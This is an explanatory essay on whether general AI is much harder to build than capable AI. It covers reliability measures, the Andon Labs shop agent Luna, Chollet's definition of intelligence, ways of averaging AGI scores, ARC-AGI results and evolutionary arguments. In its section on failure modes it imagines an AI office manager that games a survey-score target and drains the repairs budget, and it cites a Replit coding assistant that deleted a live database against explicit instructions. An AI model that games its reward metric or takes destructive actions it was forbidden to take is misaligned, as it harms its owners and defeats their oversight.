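# Is General AI Much Harder to Build than Capable AI, and Would Early Attempts Break Down?

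## What the claim says and what it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that can learn and carry out nearly any intellectual task a person can, including tasks its makers did not prepare it for. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. So far, they and others have built capable systems, which perform well on particular tasks or in particular fields, regardless of how well they do elsewhere. Some people argue that general AI is far harder to build than capable systems, and that the first attempts will therefore crash, loop, drift or fall apart. If they are right, impressive results in mathematics or programming are a poor guide to when general AI will arrive, and the first projects to attempt it should expect a long period of breakdowns.

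The argument centers on the difficulty gap, which is how much harder it is to build a general AI than a capable system. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what one includes on each side of the comparison.

### Skill, generality and reliability

Older capable systems are narrow. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes narrow AI as a system that developers train for one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising images, and must retrain for anything new. Chatbots are much broader, as are the agents built on them, which are programs that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. But a broad system is not necessarily general, because it may do well at ten thousand tasks that resemble its training and fail at one that does not.

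Writers also disagree about what else general AI must have. Aguirre defines it as high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, and observes that current systems tend to have some of these without the others. For example, a system may be capable but narrow, or general but in need of constant supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead grade an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how far it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They use these grades to profile systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car. Every property added to the definition of general AI widens the gap between it and capable AI. If the definition includes carrying out tasks, and not only answering questions about them, it already includes some autonomy.

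Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it can do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, they divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how bad a failure can be. One of their measures shows why reliability differs from skill. They run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, and score consistency as (2*p* − 1)². A system scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A system that fails every time also scores 1, because its user knows what to expect.

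Suppose an AI proves theorems of the kind mathematicians publish, and its owners then put it in charge of a six-person office for a month. The proofs show that the system is capable, but not that it can run the office, where the work is easy hour by hour but arrives in no particular order: a supplier bills twice, two people ask for the same week off, the landlord changes the door code. The system is not general enough if it has no way of dealing with some of these problems, and not reliable enough if it can deal with all of them but slips often enough to ruin the month. Rerunning the same day many times would help to distinguish the two, since a system without the ability fails on every run and an unreliable one succeeds on some.

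Reliability and generality can also occur separately. A pocket calculator is reliable but not at all general, while a brilliant colleague may have broad abilities and still miss half their deadlines.

The office half of this example has a real counterpart. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, gave an agent named Luna a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and a debit card, and told it to make a profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months. The loss alone proves little, because the lease costs $7,500 a month and many human shopkeepers lose money in their first season. Luna's lapses in ordinary administration are more telling. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, and it posted an employee's salary in a public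 channel.

Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs had to ask Luna to search its memory for the policy before it recommended dismissal, and that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By then Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model from Anthropic rather than a program written for shopkeeping, according to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*.

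Anthropic says that its shop-running agent Claudius "didn't work" financially when it worked alone, and that the company then gave Claudius a second AI as its chief executive. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a good start for a Stockholm café under another agent, Mona, but it covers only the first two weeks, whereas Luna neglected its own policy for months. Each of these trials involved a single shop, with people in the background and no human-run shop for comparison. They show that there is an observable gap between skill and dependable management, but not how large it is or how long it will last.

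### Three premises and a conclusion

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows, with the conclusion in fourth place.

1. Generality is a further property, beyond skill at many tasks.
2. That property is much harder to build than the skills are.
3. A mind assembled from working parts can fail in ways that the parts do not.
4. So the first attempts at general AI will fail visibly, and general AI will come later than the performance of capable systems suggests.

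People who think generality is nothing more than a long list of skills expect the gap between capable and general AI to close as developers add those skills. Kriuk (2026) disagrees in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph. He argues that making models larger turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence", which covers more tasks without becoming general.

The claim about assembly is separate from the claim about difficulty. General AI could be very hard to build yet work smoothly once built, or it could be fairly easy to build yet break down constantly. Luna is a small example of the assembly claim. The agent could write a policy, had the attendance record, and reached a sensible conclusion once somebody asked it to compare the two. But for months it did not bring these together without a prompt, a fault that a test of any one of those abilities would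 have missed.

The conclusion contains two predictions, that early attempts will fail and that general AI will be delayed, and here too the first could be true without the second. The pseudonymous blogger titotal defended the first in an essay called *the first agi will be a buggy mess*. One reader agreed that the first version would be a mess but replied that developers would keep fixing it, and that the first version to run well enough to do anything might already be a threat. If so, early attempts could fail visibly and general AI could still follow quickly. Early failures imply a delay only if the faults are slow to repair, which depends on the kind of difficulty involved.

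### Three readings of "much harder"

On one reading, capable systems lack some mechanism that general intelligence needs, nobody has found it yet, and more of the present work will not supply it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds a strong version of this view. He suspects that human-level AI is among the problems that require a great deal of new technology and many first-rate contributors, and that it will take hundreds of years. Kriuk is more specific about what is missing. He grants that large models handle a great variety of tasks, but he gives them only partial credit for adapting to a new task without a person retuning them, because somebody still has to choose the prompt or the settings for further training. He gives them almost no credit for changing their own structure to suit a problem, because a large language model remains a large language model even when the question suits a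 simple decision tree. If a mechanism is missing, we can infer little from the trend in capable systems about when general AI will arrive, since someone could find that mechanism next year or in a century.

On a second reading, general AI needs the same kind of work as capable systems but far more of it: larger models, more data and more computing power. Kriuk attributes this view to much of the research community and nearly all of industry, and argues against it. On this reading, "much harder" means something like a hundred or a thousand times the cost, and forecasters can extrapolate because the pace of progress depends on money and chips.

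Another possibility is that most of the abilities already exist and the remaining work is making them reliable. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, argued this in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first "nine". Reaching 99% adds a second nine and 99.9% a third, and in his experience "every single nine is the same amount of work". His team got through two or three nines in about five years.

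The arithmetic explains why a good demonstration can mislead. An AI office manager that makes 100 consequential decisions a month gets ten wrong at a 90% success rate, one wrong at 99%, and about one wrong every ten months at 99.9%. Each of these two improvements takes as much work as the whole demonstration did, though the first raises the success rate by nine percentage points and the second by less than one. On this reading, how much harder general AI is to build depends on how many nines of reliability the job requires. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

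The readings can be true together. For example, a missing mechanism for long-term memory would show up as poor reliability. But they lead to different expectations about the mathematician in the office. If an ingredient is missing, the mathematician should fail at the same points each time its owners rerun the month, and so should a larger model of the same design. If the gap is one of quantity, each larger model should get further. If the problem is dependability, some runs should already go well from the first day to the last, and progress should mean making those runs common.

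### Four ways an attempt can fail

Titotal's essay used "bug" for every sort of fault. A reader objected that the word covered everything from a program dividing by zero to a mind holding false beliefs, and Titotal agreed that it would make sense to separate them. Four outcomes need separate names, and an imagined AI office manager can illustrate all four. It has access to the calendar, email and bank account of a small office, and its instructions are to keep the office running within its budget.

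In a crash, the system stops doing anything useful, for example by halting or looping. On the ninth day, an invoice arrives in an odd format. The accounting program returns an error, and the manager is still resending the same request the next morning. Emails go unanswered and the invoice remains unpaid.

Instability is a failure in which the system keeps running but its goals, beliefs or behaviour drift or swing. The manager starts the month requiring a week's notice for leave. By the second week that rule has dropped out of its working notes, and it approves every request. After people complain about an empty office one Friday, it refuses all leave, including leave it has already granted. Its decisions on any single day look consistent, so the instability is visible only over a longer period.

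An incoherent manager's behaviour is too inconsistent for any one goal to explain, though it need not change over time. For example, two employees might submit identical taxi receipts on the same afternoon, and the manager pays one and rejects the other. One line of research measures incoherence as the share of a system's error that comes from variance (scatter between runs) rather than bias (a steady lean in one direction). Suppose the right monthly order for supplies is $500, and over many reruns the manager's orders average $510 with a standard deviation of $20. The average squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, 10² + 20² = 500. Variance accounts for 400 of that, so the incoherence is 80%. A manager that ordered $530 on every run would have a larger squared error, 900, but its incoherence would be zero.

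That second manager might be bad at estimating, or it might be misaligned. Misalignment is the consistent pursuit of a goal that the designers did not intend. Suppose the owners judge the manager by a monthly staff survey, and training has left it pursuing a high survey score instead of a well-run office. It grants every request, uses repair money to buy better coffee, and sends out the survey the day after a free lunch. It forgets nothing and treats similar cases the same way, so it is reliable but still misaligned. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with its user's.

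A crash takes away most of the system's power to do harm, but work goes undone, a payroll run may stop halfway, and a loop that contains a payment will keep paying. After any of the other three failures, the manager still controls the bank account. An unstable or incoherent system does harm without aiming to, sometimes in a single step. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against explicit instructions. The misaligned manager is the one whose harm adds up, because its actions push in the same direction every day and it can plan around whatever obstructs them.

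The outcomes also differ in how soon anybody would notice them, which matters for the prediction that early attempts will fail visibly. The office would notice a crash within hours. It would notice the drifting leave policy when somebody compared this week with last, and the problem with the taxi receipts when two colleagues happened to talk. The misaligned manager would have excellent survey results, which its owners might mistake for success until the roof leaked and they found the repairs budget empty.

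## Why skill at many tasks may not add up to general intelligence

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In the decades that followed, many researchers believed that chess at that level required humanlike planning, learning and reasoning, so anyone who built a champion would be well on the way to general AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction, but it could only play chess. François Chollet, who sets out the first premise in detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), observes that neither the program nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything except similar board games.

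### The first-step fallacy

The "first-step fallacy" is the assumption that AI research moves along a single line with general AI at the end, so that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards it. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the fallacy, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the term known. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. AI researchers objected, including Papert (1968), who replied to Hubert Dreyfus in an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*.

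The comparison works because we already know that trees stop short of the moon. Nobody knows the limits of AI methods in the same way, so the fallacy shows only that an early success is weak evidence that a method will go further, not that it won't. Dreyfus and Mitchell both thought the obstacle was common sense, the unspoken background knowledge that people bring to every situation.

Common-sense questions have since stopped being much of an obstacle for AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks, for example, whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and it gives full marks for common sense even to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But a system that can answer such questions may still fail to use the same knowledge unprompted. Luna, the shop-running agent, could very likely have explained why a shop needs staff, but it still approved the leave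 that closed the shop.

Mitchell puts the first-step fallacy first in her list of four fallacies, though *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke, counts five in her talk. She illustrates it with three systems that people hailed as steps towards something larger: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 is an awkward example in hindsight, because OpenAI developed it into the models that now write software and prove theorems, while neither Deep Blue nor Watson led to more general systems. In 2021 nobody could have told from the announcements alone which of the three was different.

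The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The third is being misled by the names given to programs and tests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He suggested calling the same part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. Mitchell says tests are misnamed in the same way. By 2021 the best programs had beaten the measured human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that machines understood language. But programs can succeed on many such tests through shortcuts, statistical patterns in the questions that give away the answers. For the same reason, a result called an "AGI score" may not measure general intelligence.

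The last of the four fallacies, that intelligence is entirely in the brain and needs no body, is the hardest to test. Language models have acquired a wide range of abilities without bodies, but a critic can reply that they learned from writing by humans, who drew on bodily experience. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the question by leaving movement and touch out of their definition.

### Moravec's paradox

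The second fallacy has its own literature. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this by evolution. Our senses and movements rest on about a billion years of refinement, which we use without noticing, while deliberate reasoning is a recent and thin layer on top. We therefore underrate the difficulty of the old abilities and overrate that of the new ones. (Whether evolution's timetable tells engineers anything about their own is a separate question.)

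Moravec's paradox supports the first premise because it shows that we can't judge machines' abilities the way we judge people's. We can safely assume that a person who can prove a theorem can also find their way around a house, but a machine that can do the harder task may not be able to do the easier one. For example, OpenAI says in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, and that the company was puzzled to see the same model score poorly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games.

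But the paradox describes the order in which machines gain abilities, and those that come late may still come. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines. Four years later Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing and most of the marks for speech. The same table has zeros for visual reasoning and for working out an unstated sorting rule using only the feedback "right" or "wrong", a task that psychologists use with ordinary patients. So the list of things that are easy for people but hard for machines has shortened since 2021, and some of the items still on it in 2025 involved learning.

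### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet argues that a developer can give a system skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that stores the right action for every situation it has met, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, this program could master any video game. It would still be almost unable to deal with anything outside its examples, and more examples would not change that.

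OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals, but it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. A fair measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent, and no single skill demonstrates intelligence except the skill of learning new ones.

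He also grades how far a system's competence extends beyond its experience:

- none, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility;
- local, for new cases of a familiar task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs;
- broad, for unforeseen situations across a whole field of activity, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen;
- extreme, for entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with old ones.

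He uses "generality" only for extreme generalization across the range of things people do. But he says that general intelligence is a matter of degree and that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people navigate well in two dimensions but very badly in four. His argument therefore supports a modest form of the first premise, in which generality is different from accumulated skill but need not be a single missing part.

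The online essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from late 2025, draws on the distinction between skill and general intelligence to put the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. This is partly because most human work keeps changing and offers too little data for AI that learns as slowly as DeepMind's AlphaStar. That program reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after 60,000 years of play against itself. A human professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

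The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, because the 23 years leave out the part of their preparation that evolution supplied. It also counts all of a model's training, which developers do only once. The relevant measure for a finished model is how quickly it learns something new. Another question in the essay was why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific field. If OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is sound, that question was out of date within a year, but the point about slow learning does not depend on it.

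Others object to the definition itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether such a broad concept can be reduced to that alone. There is also a practical objection. Chollet concedes that if someone wants a particular task done exactly as specified, performance on that task is the right measure. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a forecasting prize, predicts that general AI will arrive within five to ten years, but that a thousand narrow networks with the same data and computing power would outperform it at any real business objective. If so, the first premise could be true and still matter little to anyone buying the technology.

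### How the choice of average changes the verdict

If generality is a matter of degree, one can try to put a number on it. Hendrycks and colleagues define general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which psychologists base most modern intelligence tests, and weight them equally. The overall score is the arithmetic mean:

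AGI score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀) / 10

where each *s* is a score from 0% to 100% on one ability. GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. GPT-5 scores 100% in mathematics and 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what it has learned from recent experience.

An arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that is very fast but cannot retain anything between sessions deserves nine points out of a hundred for its speed. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation, using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

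*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. At *p* = 0, where the formula itself breaks down, its limit is the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower the exponent, the more the weakest ability drags down the result. Fourati then averages over the whole range, which amounts to measuring the area under the curve:

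Coherence score = ½ ∫ *M*(*p*) d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

An AI office manager might score 90% at bookkeeping, writing and scheduling, but 1% at remembering last week. The arithmetic mean of its scores is (90 + 90 + 90 + 1) / 4, or about 68%. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 1, or about 29%, and the harmonic mean is about 4%. A manager that scored 68% on all four would get 68% by every method.

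| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager, memory at 1% | 68% | 29% | 4% | 32% |
| Office manager, memory at 10% | 70% | 52% | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-4, from Fourati | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5, from Fourati | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati uses 58% for GPT-5 where the current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper has 57%.)

GPT-5 is more than halfway to general AI by the arithmetic mean, but only a quarter of the way by the coherence score. The choice of measure also affects which improvements appear to help most. Fourati hypothetically raises GPT-5's memory score from 0% to 30% and leaves its other scores unchanged. This adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. If abilities really do depend on one another in this way, fixing one severe weakness could quickly bring general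 AI much closer, which would weaken the case for expecting a long delay.

The stricter scores depend heavily on how they are calculated, though. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one part in a million. GPT-5 scores 16% with that floor, but the same ten scores give about 39% with a floor of 1%. The choice of tests matters even more. When Fourati applies the coherence score to 17 published benchmarks instead of the ten human abilities, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets 67%, largely because those benchmarks do not test lasting memory.

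A deaf mathematician is also a counterexample to the harmonic mean. She would score zero for hearing, which would put her general intelligence at about zero. The arithmetic mean would take off ten points, which is also questionable but less absurd. Using any strict average requires an argument about which abilities are indispensable, and the formula can't supply one. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

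Developers can also use a model's strong abilities to cover for its weak ones, for example by feeding it a very long record of past events because it cannot remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that they create an illusion of generality. No method of averaging scores solves this problem. An engineer might object that people also make up for limited memory, by using notebooks.

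### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test to measure directly how well a test-taker learns new tasks. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which psychologists think people are born with or learn very early. They are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation.

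*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took neural networks' persistent difficulty with these puzzles as a sign of a basic limit in their design. That is now wrong for the first version of the puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

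The second version came out in 2025, after developers had overcome the first by using far more computing power. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). Among commercial models, GPT-5 Pro reached about 18%, and Google reported 31% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Version 3 replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of passive reasoning, whereas this one requires an agent to adapt as it plays. No model reached 1% at launch. In the March 2026 edition of the paper that introduced the test, the best score was 0.37%, from a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that had nearly solved version 1. An April revision put Claude Opus 4.6 at the top with 0.50%.

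Gemini's two results are very direct evidence for the first premise, since its near-perfect performance on one test of new learning was almost no guide to its performance on the next. But scores on the second test then rose. ARC Prize reported 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model, at a cost of $26,000.

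On the same day, ARC Prize also recorded 99.9% for the same model. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines how much of the past it can see. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own methods for managing what its model retains. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI highlighted the higher figure in its announcement and gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work.

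In July, OpenAI showed how much a harness can matter by tripling GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model. It let Sol keep its earlier reasoning and switched on compaction, which condenses a long history to make room for more. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

Which of Astra's two scores matters depends on the question. Comparing companies requires the Standard harness score. The other score is a reasonable measure of whether a deployable system can learn these games, because a general method of keeping notes contains no knowledge of any particular puzzle. It supplies less task-specific skill than Deep Blue's built-in chess knowledge did. But it is also the sort of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, and *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained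 Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers keep patching a design that does not produce systematic reasoning on its own. The 37-point gap between two ways of keeping notes gives that argument some support.

High accuracy on any test in the series does not show efficiency, which was the point of Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, finds systems with similar accuracy whose costs differ more than a thousandfold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, in which case even a perfect score would show only that a system had gained another skill.

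The scores are nonetheless evidence against the second premise, that generality is much harder to build than skill. If these tests measure even part of what capable systems lacked, developers supplied much of that part in six months. Still, a system can improve in one respect while declining in another. In December 2026, the blogger thezvi judged in *AI #197* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

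### The case that generality came from scaling

Companies built language models by training one kind of network to predict text, making it larger and giving it more data. The same network turned out to handle tasks in law, medicine and programming, though rather badly at first. This does not fit the arguments so far, which describe general AI as something developers would have to assemble from narrow skills or add to them. It should also have surprised anyone who held in 2021 that progress in one field of AI is little evidence of progress in the others.

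*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) offers a way to check whether the breadth reflects something common to all the tasks. Psychologists speak of general intelligence because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. Krakauer ran the same kind of analysis on 19 language models, using five tests that covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation between models, which we would not expect if they had acquired each skill separately.

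The pattern then weakened. On four tests, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger. It accounted for 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, which companies trained to reason at length before answering. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, although a general factor remains. However, the 64% figure comes from only four models, and he calls his results provisional.

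Even the 90% may have a more ordinary explanation. Newer models are better than older ones at everything, and that alone makes their scores rise together. All of them also learned from much the same text. Krakauer cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which also found a strong common factor. They concluded that it reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge, with little sign of the ability to reason about new problems. Kriuk's phrase "broader narrow intelligence" would describe a system with broad knowledge but little of that ability.

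The case from scaling is strong against the version of the first premise that says breadth requires a special mechanism, because models became broader as they grew. It is weaker against the version about tasks unlike anything in a model's training, because it does not show that breadth extends to them, and the ARC-AGI-3 launch scores suggest that in early 2026 it often did not. Some theorists claim to prove from computational complexity that no training of this kind could ever produce general AI, and test scores cannot settle that claim. The case from scaling also bears on the third premise, about minds assembled from working parts. The models themselves are not assemblies, but the agents built on them are, with separate memory, tools and instructions, and Luna's trouble with its attendance policy arose from the interaction of those parts.

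### Generality as a threshold

Some people who write about AI safety accept that generality is real and distinct from skill, but deny that developers will approach it gradually. They think a mind either can build new concepts from its earlier ones without limit or cannot. They compare this ability to Turing completeness, which lets a computer run any program given enough time and memory, and which no amount of speed can replace. As evidence, they point out that people can work out why any animal behaves as it does, while no animal can do the same for people, and that scientists have yet to find a process that people cannot model at all.

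Critics reply that even very simple systems can be Turing complete, including a row of cells that follows one trivial rule. If the threshold for general intelligence is similarly low, AI systems may have crossed it years ago without anyone noticing, and all progress since then may have been ordinary improvement. They add that logic, strategy games, language and art each once seemed to require a general core, but that engineers built systems capable of each without first finding one.

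An intermediate position uses the sum 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ and so on, where one can read *r* as the amount of further insight that each new insight leads to. The sum is 2 at *r* = 0.5, 5 at 0.8, and 10 at 0.9, and it has no limit at *r* = 1. A steady increase in *r* would therefore bring respectable, growing returns for a long time and then an abrupt change, even though *r* itself never changed abruptly. Forecasters who extended the early part of that curve would predict a date for general AI that was far too late.

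The threshold view allows the first premise to be true even if the wait is short, but it makes the premise harder to test, because a weak general AI might look from the outside just like a very capable system. One proposed test is to train a model only on what people knew up to a certain year and see whether it can make the discoveries that followed. If the discoveries came soon after that year, the model may succeed by combining ideas that were already close together. If they came eighty years later, most people would fail too, though they are generally intelligent. Some interval in between should separate general systems from merely capable ones, but the test's proposers do not know how to find it.

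## Arguments from evolution and computational complexity about how hard general AI is

Test scores don't show how much harder general AI is to build than capable AI, so some people have tried to settle the question with theory. Some argue that general AI is within reach because evolution produced general intelligence without a designer. Others argue that it is far out of reach, either because no feasible computation could learn to behave like a person or because hardly any possible mind would work.

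### Evolution as evidence that general AI is feasible

Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why perception is hard for machines, but he also took encouragement from it. He thought that animals and people show that intelligent machines are possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

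In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) say engineers could use this fact either by repeating evolution on computers or by taking its success as a sign that the problem is not extremely hard and solving it by their own methods.

Repeating evolution on a computer would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom count about 10¹⁹ insects alive at a time, give each as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), and add a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would mean running these neurons a billion times faster than real time. A simple model that uses 1,000 operations per second for each neuron would therefore need 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Their full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, and the fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip much of this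 computation, since a good deal of natural selection acted on traits like immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom cannot tell whether that would reduce the total by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. The developers of language models took a different route, starting from text that people had already written.

The more general argument is that if evolution found a design for intelligence without foresight, the design can't be extremely hard to find, and engineers who can plan ahead should find one too. The weak point is the inference that intelligence was not hard to evolve because it evolved here. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds. In one, simple improvements lead all the way from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰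 planets with life produces it. In both worlds, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, so that fact alone can't tell them which world they are in.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a separate numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, compared with only 1% of people if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that you should favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Before you consider your room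 number, the odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of tails. The evidence from the room number cancels this, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

Under self-sampling, our existence is no evidence about which world we are in, because every evolved observer in either world will find that evolution worked. Under self-indication, it is overwhelming evidence for the easy world. Someone who began undecided would end up thinking the easy world 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one, because it contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us. Shulman and Bostrom concede that many readers will object to such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. Self-indication would also make anyone who thought there was even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist certain that they do.

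People who reject self-indication have to look at the details of the evolutionary record. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, but they won't necessarily find that it evolved several times. On Earth, the last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants evolved their intelligence separately. This is good evidence that animal intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. It is weaker evidence about human intelligence, because an octopus's brain may be like a chess program, good at what it does but impossible to extend.

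Shulman lists three possible explanations of the animal evidence in a slide presentation. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, like the intelligence of crows and octopuses. It may instead be a hard step beyond what those animals have. Or their common ancestor may have happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to build on. If human intelligence is a hard step, biology also has a gap in difficulty between capable and general intelligence, with many skilled animals but only one general one.

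### Hard steps and the timing of evolution

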